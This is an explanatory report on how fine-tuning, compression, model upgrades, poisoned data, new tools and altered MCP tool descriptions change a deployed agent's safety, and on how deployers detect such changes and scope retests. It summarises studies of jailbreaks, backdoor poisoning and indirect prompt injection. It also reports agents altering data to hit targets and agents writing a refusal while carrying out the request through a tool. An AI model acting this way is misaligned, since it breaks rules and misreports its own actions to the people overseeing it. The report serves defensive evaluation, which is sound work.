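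In the worst case, Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69 to 55 percent, which a quality check would probably have caught. After LoRA training on 5,000 examples, the score was still 65 percent, but the model now complied with almost half of the harmful requests. A company with a few thousand old conversations and a small budget might well train its model this way and not notice the problem.

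The damage from fine-tuning takes little training to repair once somebody notices it. Guo and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. As evidence, they copied final-layer activity from a safe version of Llama into its fine-tuned copy, which restored 97 percent of the original preference for refusing. After the 100-example fine-tuning runs, further training on only 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero.

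These are mid-sized models, and each figure averages only two training runs. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar effect in three models that accept sound, where the jailbreak success rate rose from single digits to as much as 87 percent. The 87 percent figure was the worst result from several datasets, and the researchers had filtered the training data, so ordinary fine-tuning may raise the rate less.

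### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on bad examples of one task can make it worse at very different tasks, an effect that researchers call emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), researchers discovered the effect when OpenAI's GPT-4o, after training on only insecure code, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

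Later experiments also found large effects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers from 0 to 41 percent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a share of 28 percent, based on 2,100 answers and three training runs. Blocking one specific pattern of internal activity during training lowered that share to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference.

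Few owners would deliberately train an agent on bad advice, but they might do it by accident. If employees misled customers about their right to return goods in many of the shop's old conversations, the agent could learn to mislead customers as well as to sound friendly.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause misaligned behaviour. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, saw refusals collapse after harmless training. But Domingues and colleagues trained more gently, with a single pass over the data and much smaller steps, and they measured eight kinds of behaviour, including deception and flattery, instead of refusals alone. The two studies suggest that the training method matters about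 as much as the data.

The exact percentages are less certain than the effect. According to Domingues and colleagues, some studies use fewer than ten questions, and the results vary with the AI judge and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. They also found that models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers can misbehave in very different ways. An owner who tracks a single score could therefore miss a change from flattery to dangerous advice.

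### Compression

Compressing a model to 4 bits rounds each of its numbers to one of only 16 possible values. The compressed model takes up about a quarter of the space and usually answers nearly as well.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether compressed models that still write well also still refuse harmful requests. The tests covered 51 combinations of model and format across six small models. In nine of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved. In the worst case, a compressed Llama 3.2 1B scored 8 points higher on quality than the original but refused 68 points less often. Formats that kept 5 or more bits never changed refusals by more than 3 points.

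Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, covered only three models but controlled the comparison more tightly. He fixed his main tests in advance and used mild 8-bit compression to measure ordinary noise. The 8-bit versions worded most replies differently, and the AI judge changed its verdict on 3 to 10 percent of prompts, but the overall rate of harmful replies barely changed. So if six of the shop's 300 test messages give a different result after an update, that alone is very weak evidence that the update affected security.

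At 4 bits, the three models behaved differently:

- Llama 3.2 3B obeyed 35 percent of 400 jailbreak prompts, down from 45 percent. It also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at spotting danger.
- Qwen2.5 3B became less safe when Kaya wrote the first few words of a compliant reply for it. The AI judge found harmful content in 24 percent of its replies, up from 18 percent, and human labelling suggested a larger rise.
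- Qwen3 4B showed no significant change.

Kaya then replaced the real rounding errors with random errors of the same size, and the effects of the random errors averaged close to zero. Reversing the real errors reversed the direction of the effect. The effect therefore depends on exactly how a tool rounds a particular model, and nobody can predict it from the number of bits.

Studies of compression disagree. Kadadekar found that two 4-bit versions of Llama 3.2 3B refused 21 to 23 percentage points less often, whereas Kaya's version became more cautious, but the two studies used different compression tools and prompts. In both studies, the popular 4-bit format Q4_K_M barely changed how often models refused, although Kadadekar still rejected one of his six Q4_K_M versions. Both studies used models small enough to run on a laptop, so they are weak evidence about the large models that providers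 host.

### Upgrades to a newer model

Newer models often resist attacks better. *JailMeter* (2026) ran a range of jailbreak methods against successive Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell, most clearly within a model family. But it also found that large models can be easier to attack than small ones, because small models often fail to follow a complicated jailbreak. An upgrade can likewise make a system easier to attack, as in the earlier example of instructions in base64.

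*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, using two automated attacks. One reworded each request many times, using the replies to guide later attempts. The other tried a single persuasive phrasing. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges called the reply harmful.

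| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 (newest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewording | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive attempt | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both together | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

The change from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 halved the attack success rate, and the minor update to Fable 5.1 then tripled it. Franco's test of Fable 5.1 came months later and used a newer attacking model, which may explain part of the rise. It probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because persuasion became 18 times as successful while repeated rewording became less than twice as successful.

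Older tricks, such as encoding a request or hiding it in a role-play, succeeded 97 times in about 94,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. A regression suite of such tricks would have recorded almost no successful attacks on either model.

Two other studies found that newer versions are sometimes more vulnerable to attack. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports attack success rates of 21, 19, 34 and 12 percent for four successive generations of Google's Gemma. Each figure averages only three runs, too few for the rise in the third generation to be statistically significant. Still, attacks succeeded more often in every third-generation run than in any run of the second or fourth generation.

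*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) covers nine model upgrades from different companies. It gives agents 40 tasks in which breaking the rules, for example by altering data, helps them hit a performance target. Five of the new models broke the rules less often than their predecessors, and four did so more often. Only two of these changes were clearly larger than chance would explain, and both were increases: from 40 percent with Grok 4.1 to 63 percent with Grok 4.20, and from 6 percent with GPT-5.1 to 21 percent with GPT-5.5. In three of the other upgrades, the violations became less severe. The benchmark measures how willing agents are to break rules under pressure. It does not measure their resistance to fraudsters, because nobody attacks them in the tests.

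Problems can also come and go between versions. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) measured how often code written by AI works but isn't secure. For three Chinese developers' models, this rate rose in the middle versions and had fallen again by the newest. Comparing only the first and latest versions would have missed the increase, even though it affected customers using the middle versions.

An upgrade may also change which attacks work. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models to find out how much of this is luck. They compared 91 jailbreak templates on pairs of models:

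- If two models came from the same initial training run and differed only in the random order of their later safety training, the best template for one was also the best for the other in 67 percent of pairs.
- If the initial training had also started from a different random seed, with exactly the same data, this happened in only 27 percent of pairs.

Old attacks were still useful, though, because the prompts that worked best on one model worked about 93 percent as often on a model from a different initial run. The shop can keep its 300 messages as a first check on a new model, but its testers should search again for the strongest attack. It would also help to ask the provider whether both versions come from the same base model. The percentages may not hold for commercial models, which are far larger than the billion-parameter models Chang and colleagues used.

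### Poisoned training data

Researchers long assumed that attackers who plant text in a model's training data had to control a certain percentage of that data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest models, those 250 made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

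The same pattern held for fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, success depended on the number of poisoned examples, almost regardless of how much clean data they added. So if someone had planted conversations in the shop's training data, adding thousands of genuine ones would offer little protection. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text weakened a hidden behaviour, but slowly and unevenly.

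A retest is unlikely to find a hidden behaviour of this kind, because the model acts normally until the trigger appears. All 300 of the shop's messages could give the same results before and after the poisoning. The money is better spent on checking who can add to the training data. It is also unclear whether the number 250 applies to behaviours that are harder to teach than gibberish, or to the most capable models, which are much larger than 13 billion parameters.

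### Planted text in what the agent reads

When only employees wrote the shop's help articles, outsiders could not attack the model through them. Once the model also reads customers' posts, the success rate of such attacks depends on how well the model resists them.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models through text planted in e-mails, files, web pages and similar sources. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final reply. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5 percent, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

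*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models. Direct attacks succeeded 5.7 percent of the time, while attacks through text planted in outside content succeeded 27.1 percent of the time. For prohibited actions, the figures were 4.2 and 36.8 percent. The two kinds of attack came from different scenarios, which may account for some of the gap, but it is too large to ignore. When the organisers later tried up to ten attacks from a selected set on the models, the success rate approached 100 percent for most models.

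The two competitions used different models and rules, so their percentages aren't comparable, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested. Contestants in the more recent one had an easier job than a real attacker because they could see the whole conversation in advance and the agent always read their text. At the shop, the search would first have to pick the attacker's post from all the others. That might happen every day for a post about late parcels but never for one about an obscure product.

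### Instructions and filters

Changing the wording of a task can also change how often agents break rules. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* gives each task in two versions, one that mentions the performance target as an expectation and one that orders the agent to make sure it meets the target. Across 12 models and 473 pairs of runs, agents broke the rules in 29 percent of the runs with the softer wording and 34 percent of those with the order.

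The outcome differed in 80 of the pairs, or 17 percent, even though the overall effect looks small. In 50 pairs only the order led to a violation, and in the other 30 only the softer wording did. Some of these differences may be noise, since each version ran once and Kaya's results show that small changes easily flip individual outcomes. Even so, a manager who adds one firm sentence to the system prompt could make the agent safer in some situations and less safe in others, with little change in the average violation rate.

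The agent's role may matter more. In two tasks that involved checking experimental data against a threshold, agents broke the rules in 67 percent of runs when preparing a journal article and 4.5 percent when preparing a grant application. The tasks weren't identical, so the role may not explain the whole difference.

Adding a few fixed words, without any retraining, can also change attack success by more than 50 percentage points. Guo and colleagues took two versions of Llama that fine-tuning had made less secure and started every reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Attack success fell from 60 to 2 percent in one version and from 86 to 35 percent in the other. This would not be a practical defense for a shop, because its agent would open every reply with a refusal.

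Comparable experiments on filters are hard to find, but small adjustments may matter a lot. If a company loosens a filter so that it stops 90 percent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, instead of 95 percent, twice as many get through. The company can measure this with little effort by sending the same attacks through the old and new settings.

### Adding a tool

A model can refuse harmful requests less often when it has tools than in a plain chat. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that accept images as well as text, with and without tools, on three sets of harmful requests. For every model in the main comparison, the rate of failing to refuse was higher with tools on every set, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the lowest rate without tools, went from 13.6 to 18.1 percent.

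Other researchers compared what models write with what they do. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts and found that models sometimes used a tool to carry out requests they had refused in chat. In the worst cases, they did this for 66 percent of the refused requests. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that when seven open models made a harmful tool call, they also wrote a refusal in the same turn 34 percent of the time.

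At the shop, the agent could tell a fraudster "I'm sorry, I can't refund that order" while the refund goes through. Testers who read only the chat would record a successful refusal, so they need to count the refunds actually issued.

Training a model to refuse harmful tool calls helps in some cases. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, three models made fewer harmful calls after this training and kept at least 95 percent of their harmless ones. Two others also stopped using the tool for harmless requests, which would make an agent secure but unable to do its job.

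A tool can affect refusals even if the agent never uses it. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that much of the change appears as soon as the model can see the tool, before anyone asks it to act. So when the shop adds e-mail, it should rerun its refund tests too, even though the refund tool hasn't changed. At the conference covered by ITPro, Google DeepMind's John Flynn described a mismatch between a model's ranking on its own and its risk inside an application, which these results may help explain.

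### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

The most serious effect of a new connection may be to make a data leak possible, even if the model's refusals don't change. An agent can leak private data to an outsider if it can read that data, read text the outsider has written, and send information somewhere the outsider can see. If it lacks any one of these abilities, this kind of leak can't happen, however easily the model is fooled. A connection that adds the last missing ability can therefore take the risk from zero to serious.

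Multiplication shows the size of the jump. Let u be the number of sources that strangers can write to, p the number of private data stores and o the number of ways to send something to a stranger. The number of possible routes for a leak is

u × p × o

Suppose the shop's agent reads customers' posts (u = 1) and can look up order histories and addresses (p = 2). Its replies go only to the customer in the chat, not to whoever wrote the post, so o = 0 and there are no routes. Connecting the agent to e-mail lets it send messages to strangers (o = 1) and receive messages from them (u = 2), which raises the number of routes from zero to four.

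Permissions offer little protection here. The agent is allowed to read orders and send e-mail, so each step looks normal. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) makes the same point about tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to other software. An attack can come from how the tools combine, even if every tool in the chain is legitimate.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) searches public MCP tools for such combinations. Its software reads each tool's description and sorts the tools by whether they can bring in outside text, collect private data or disclose information. It then runs the tools to confirm what they can do. An owner could sort an agent's dozen tools the same way in about an hour, and update the list whenever someone proposes another tool.

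The formula counts routes but doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed. A model that almost always ignores planted instructions makes each route less dangerous, but the shop can't rely on that if one success exposes a customer's address. Removing a route is more dependable. For example, the shop could have one agent read customers' posts and another read orders, with neither able to access both. This works only if the first agent can't pass free text to the second, because that text can carry the planted instruction.

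### Tools that change after approval

An MCP tool comes with a description of what it does and how to use it. This description is part of the model's input, so whoever controls the description can try to influence the agent. A supplier that runs the tool on its own server can rewrite the description after the shop has approved it.

*ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing MCP, explains why the shop might not find out. Once a user has approved a tool, the connecting software typically doesn't check the full definition again, so the tool can change its behaviour without a new approval if it keeps its name and version number. In one example, a desktop wallpaper program later starts searching the user's documents for financial information. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, also reports that current software doesn't alert users when a definition changes.

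The shop could save a fingerprint of each tool's description (a short code computed from the text) and block the tool if the fingerprint changes. This takes almost no effort, but it would miss some changes. *MCP-38* notes that a supplier can change the program behind a tool without changing its description.

Testers need attacks written specifically for tool descriptions. *MCPTox* (2025) moved ordinary prompt injections into tool descriptions and found that their success rate dropped sharply. Testers who reuse their old attack texts could therefore wrongly conclude that the descriptions are safe. None of these three works shows how often suppliers alter approved tools in practice, so they don't establish how likely the danger is.

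### Effects by kind of change

The confidence ratings below reflect how well each comparison isolated the change, how much the studies agree, and how closely the tested models resemble those companies use today.

| Change | Best evidence | Size of effect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | Guo and colleagues | Attack success from 4 points lower to 69 points higher, depending on method and amount | High that it can weaken refusals, low for any particular case |
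| Fine-tuning on narrow, bad examples | Domingues and colleagues; *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* | 28 to 41 percent misaligned answers in two experiments, almost no increase with good examples | High that the effect exists, low for exact rates |
| Compression to 5 bits or more | Kadadekar; Kaya | Under 3 points | Medium, small models only |
| Compression to 4 bits | Kadadekar; Kaya | From no change to a 68-point fall in refusals; some models refuse more | Medium, small models only |
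| Upgrade to a newer model | Franco; *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* | Attack success halved in one upgrade and tripled in the next; rule-breaking up by as much as 23 points | High that either direction is possible, medium for sizes |
| Poisoned training documents | Souly and colleagues | 250 documents enough for models up to 13 billion parameters | High for simple behaviours at those sizes, low beyond them |
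| New source of untrusted text | Dziemian and colleagues; *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | From no route to 0.5 to 8.5 percent success per attempt in one competition and 27 percent in another | High that risk rises, medium for sizes |
| New wording in the instructions | *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* | Average up 4 points, different outcome in 17 percent of pairs | Low |
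| Looser filter | No comparable experiment | Unknown | Low |
| New tool | *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*; *Behavior Beyond Text* | 5.7 points more failures to refuse on average; up to 66 percent of requests refused in chat carried out by tool | Medium to high |
| Private data, untrusted text and a way out in one agent | *Parasites in the Toolchain* | From no route for a leak to at least one | High that the route exists, low for how often attackers use it |
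| Tool altered after approval | *ETDI*; *MCP-38* | No measured rate | High that it is possible, low for how often it happens |

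## Whether deployers can tell that something has changed

The shop will know about some changes that call for a retest, such as a higher refund limit, which one of its managers has to approve. A new model is harder to notice because the shop sees only a model name and the answers. If both look normal, nobody at the shop will see a reason to retest.

### What can change behind a model name

Customers' software sends requests to a model through an interface called an API, and each request names the model. If that name is an alias, the developer can change the model behind it. Abraham and Bucknall traced one alias, deepseek-chat, through DeepSeek's release notes and found that the model behind it went through ten documented releases in 19 months. A shop that tested its agent at the start and never changed a setting could have ended up with a very different model.

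A snapshot identifier should prevent this, but a model name with a version number isn't always a snapshot identifier. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites the public change log of Together AI, which hosts other developers' models. In January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, an entirely different model.

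Even if the model stays the same, the provider can change what surrounds it. Routing rules determine which model or server answers a request, so a provider might use a cheaper model when traffic is heavy. Providers also run their own filters. Microsoft's Azure, for example, filters content for OpenAI's models by default in ways that OpenAI's own API does not. A host may also compress a model, which Kadadekar found can weaken refusals. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI published the precision at which it ran each model.

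Some changes are accidents or sabotage. In 2025, altered system prompts reached users of the chatbot Grok three times, and its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees and a bad update. The same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 percent of requests to one model.

### What providers disclose

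Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used 29 questions on topics such as version names, change logs, retirement and safety evaluations, and four separate questions about the hosts. One person did all the scoring from public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author later checked whether the evidence supported each score, but did not score the companies again.

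The average was 16.4 points out of a possible 37. OpenAI had the most points, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8.

| What the company does | Companies |
|---|---|
| Offers versioned or dated model names | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps a public change log | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes safety measurements | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a name that always refers to one version | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which version each alias currently refers to | 2 of 9 |
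| Flags safety-relevant changes in its log | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact version in its safety evaluation | 1 of 9 |
| Lets an outsider link a response to the evaluation of the model that produced it | 0 of 9 |

The change logs cover new models and prices better than changes in how existing models behave. The paper is inconsistent about how many companies document these behavior changes, giving four in its text and three in its score.

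OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report doesn't identify which dated version OpenAI tested, so a deployer can't tell whether the results apply to the one it uses. Anthropic came closest to making this clear by naming the released version it had tested. But some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

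None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot used. The shop's testers therefore shouldn't assume that the results of attacks on the provider's public chatbot apply to the shop's agent.

These scores measure only public disclosure, so a company with a low score may still keep excellent records and may tell large customers about changes privately. Better disclosure is technically possible. The hosting service Replicate identifies each version by a code computed from its contents and keeps old versions available, so a customer can return to the exact version it tested.

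### The 2023 ChatGPT study

Public concern about such changes grew in 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences on several tasks. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that these readers had confused a change in behaviour with a loss of ability. In one task, the models had to say whether a number was prime, and every number in the original test was prime. The older GPT-4 usually answered yes and the newer one usually answered no, so a change in the model's usual answer looked like a loss of ability.

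This objection matters less for security. If the shop's agent used to reject doubtful refunds and now approves them, the shop loses money even if the model could still distinguish them from valid ones. The 2023 study has a more important limit: it compared versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different, so it didn't show that a model can change while its name stays the same.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) gives a more recent comparison of two tests of a model with the same name. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as many harmful behaviours as helpful ones in long conversations through the API. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. But different teams ran the two tests, which may explain part of the change.

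### Detecting a change from outside

The basic method is to send the same prompts at different times and check whether the answers differ more than chance would explain. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared hosted Llama models with the versions Meta had released. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 services gave measurably different answers. With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically caught a real difference 77 percent of the time.

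Newer methods are much cheaper. Before a model writes a token, it gives every possible token a probability, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour and asked for one token in reply. They then averaged the log probability of each of the n tokens that appeared, before and after a given moment, and calculated

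S = (1/n) × Σ |average before − average after|

In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But it needs log probabilities, and only 23 percent of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned them.

They watched 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI. That is roughly one change per service every 14 months. To limit false alarms, they counted a change only if S was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They had no independent record to check against, and no provider they asked confirmed a change. Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly but couldn't share details.

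The same group's later method, in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, works without log probabilities. At the lowest randomness setting, a model nearly always begins its answer to a given prompt with the same token. But for a few prompts, two tokens are almost equally likely to come first, and the model switches between them. Even a tiny change to the model can make one of them appear every time. For each check, Chauvin and colleagues used three answers to each of five such prompts.

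Three answers to one prompt would be far too few to tell whether a model has changed. If two tokens are exactly tied, an unchanged model gives the same token three times in a row 25 percent of the time (2 × 0.5³). With five prompts, the chance that this happens on all five is about 0.1 percent. The researchers also required a change to last at least four days. They monitored 53 services for 23 days and found changes at eight. One was Together AI's switch to Ministral, which the company's change log confirmed.

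Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a third tool, Stability Monitor, which sends 800 short requests every few hours. In controlled tests, it detected a new model, a compressed model and new serving software at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect a small change in the randomness setting. In December 2025 it raised an alarm about the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The researchers give no false-alarm rate. Several of them work for the company that makes the tool.

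### False alarms and missed changes

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured false alarms by testing 40 unchanged model configurations twice on three sets of questions. The test wrongly indicated a change in two of the 40 configurations for questions about self-interest, one for questions about accepting human control, and none for harmful requests.

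A daily check with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year. If the shop acted only after alarms on two consecutive days, it would expect to act on about one false alarm a year, provided that the errors are independent. However, it would respond a day later and be more likely to miss a small change.

But the errors may not be independent. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) found that changing how many requests a computer processed together changed one model's most likely next token on 1 percent of prompts. These were mostly prompts where two tokens were nearly tied, which are the prompts Chauvin and colleagues look for. Heavier traffic at the provider could therefore be mistaken for a new model.

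Small sets of questions also miss many changes. Kaplan's 35 harmful requests could reliably detect a change only if it was at least 11 to 23 percentage points. His 30 self-interest questions, each in six wordings, could detect a change of about 3 points when the model nearly always gave the right answer, and 6.5 to 11 points otherwise. Halving the smallest detectable change takes about four times as many questions.

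Changing a model's settings can also change its behavior. Kaplan fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its self-interest score was about the same as after training on good advice alone. With reasoning switched off, the score was 30 points worse. This was one small, deliberately altered model, so the gap may be much smaller in others. But if the shop tests with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money, its tests may have missed a problem that customers will now encounter.

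Even a very sensitive probe can miss a change if it sends the wrong input. If the provider loosens a filter that blocks only harmful messages, the answer to "x" will stay the same, so the shop would need to send messages that the filter ought to block. A probe can also miss a fault if its requests are routed to servers that work properly. If 16 percent of requests go to faulty servers at random, three requests have only a 41 percent chance of reaching at least one, while 15 have a 93 percent chance.

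A passed test also doesn't prove that a provider is supplying the right model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that such a test covers only the sampled answers. When a test finds a difference, it doesn't show whether security has become better or worse. In the log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues recommend using their method as a cheap alarm that leads to a fuller investigation. The shop could do this by running a cheap probe every hour and its 300 fraudulent messages every day.

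### Pinned versions, notice, change logs and probes

| Remedy | What it does well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | Keeps the model the same until the shop switches | Changes to the provider's filters, system prompts and servers |
| Notice clause | Gives the shop time to test before a planned change | Accidents and changes the provider considers unimportant |
| Change log | Records new models and retirements | Many changes in how existing models behave |
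| Scheduled probes | Can reveal changes that nobody announced | Changes that don't affect the answers to the probes |

Pinning means using a snapshot identifier instead of an alias. The shop's staff must then make any model upgrade themselves, so the trigger for a retest is hard to miss. The drawback is that a pinned customer won't get security fixes, such as a model change made in response to a new jailbreak, until it switches to a newer snapshot.

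Pinning also ends when the provider retires the version. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service, AWS Bedrock, listed it until 10 September. A customer could have gained 143 days by changing hosts, but the new host's filters and software might have behaved differently. If the shop waits until the last day, it may have to skip several versions and test the new one in a hurry.

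The shop's best option is probably to pin the version that customers use and run the daily tests on the alias as well. It would then see how a newer model handles fraud before switching, and could switch early if the new version fixes a serious weakness. The hard limit in the refund tool makes waiting less risky.

A notice clause could require the provider to announce retirements, new alias targets and relaxed filters some weeks in advance. Urgent security fixes need an exception, because advance notice would delay them and might alert attackers. The shop could ask to hear about those within a day of release. But a small customer may have to accept the provider's standard terms, and no clause could have made Anthropic report bugs it hadn't noticed.

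Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue in *Update Opacity* that users need some notice of updates so that they don't rely on outdated expectations, but that notice of every update would overload them. They recommend notifying users only when a change is large enough to affect how people should use the system. They are mainly concerned with people such as doctors, who have little time to read technical notes. A security team can handle more detail, particularly if software reads the change log first, but only two of the nine providers offered a log in a format suited to this. The component trigger that Abraham and Bucknall propose would make such logs more complete.

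Before setting up probes, the shop should check its contract. Six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through broad clauses about competing products. Those clauses are probably not meant to stop the shop from testing its own refund agent, but written permission would remove the doubt, especially if the shop wants to publish its results.

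## How much retesting a change needs

Once the shop learns of a change, it has to decide how much of its testing to repeat. At two changes a month, a full assessment after each one would cost €600,000 a year, which few owners could pay. The cheaper alternative is to rerun a few old attacks and call the new version tested. This can be worse than no test, because the shop then has a recent, clean result for a claim that nobody has checked.

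The usual compromise is impact analysis, in which a reviewer uses the owner's record of claims, evidence and assumptions to find what a change affects, and the team repeats only the tests that cover it.

### Finding what a change touches

Impact analysis is older than today's AI systems. NIST's *September 2011 ITL Bulletin* (2011) announced a guide to managing changes securely that included an impact analysis template. CMS, which runs the US public health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid, requires an analysis for every system change. The form in its *Security Impact Analysis (SIA)* lists many yes-or-no questions, each with the likely follow-up work. If a team replaces software with a similar version from the same vendor, minimal testing may be enough. A very different version needs at least a scan for vulnerabilities and wrong settings. A new connection requires a full assessment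 of the security controls, unless it uses a standard or already accredited service.

The distinction between similar and different versions doesn't work well for AI models. In Franco's tests, the minor update from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 tripled the attack success rate.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, offers a more precise way to compare the tested system with the changed one. He describes each result by five things: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period. He uses "projectibility" to mean whether a result justifies a claim about untested cases. An update calls for rechecking only the steps in the argument from result to claim whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes.

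In the shop's test of 300 messages, the object is the agent with a particular model, system prompt and set of tools. The cases are refund requests that arrive by chat, and the outcome is a refund paid. If the provider replaces the model, the shop can keep the messages, the definition of success and the scoring method, but it needs new results. If the provider won't say what it changed, Reynolds would restrict what the system may do rather than assume that the old results still apply.

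*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, also aims to avoid complete recertification after every change. Minor changes may need only targeted regression tests. Changes to the robot's body, its physical authority, its exposure to hazards or its core behaviour may require a new evaluation of the whole system. For a software agent, the equivalent of physical authority is what it can do with its tools. By that standard, giving the shop's agent access to e-mail is a big change, even if an engineer can connect it in ten minutes. The survey lists working out which evidence a new tool invalidates as an open problem, so owners shouldn't expect a finished method.

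Srivastava proposes a simple table for the decision, with default values that he calls illustrative:

| How much the evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| To a relevant degree | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing permission to operate until a deadline, but it can't support new permissions. "Invalid" evidence no longer supports the claim.

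The table has two weaknesses for security. First, the size of an edit is a poor guide to the size of its effect. A small edit to the system prompt would count as a patch and often require no retesting, but in one benchmark a firmer instruction changed the outcome in 17 percent of pairs. Second, a record can name only components that existed when somebody wrote it, so no earlier record at the shop will list the e-mail connection as a dependency. The shop should therefore also record what the agent lacks, for example "the agent cannot send anything outside the chat".

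Reviewers will still miss some dependencies, so it helps to run the 300 messages after every change, even one that looks harmless. At 2 cents a conversation, each run costs $6. If the results shift after a change that wasn't expected to affect them, the list is incomplete. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) similarly proposes a frozen regression suite that runs automatically when the model, the prompt templates or the retrieval ranking changes, or after a major update to the documents. It doesn't include new tools among these triggers.

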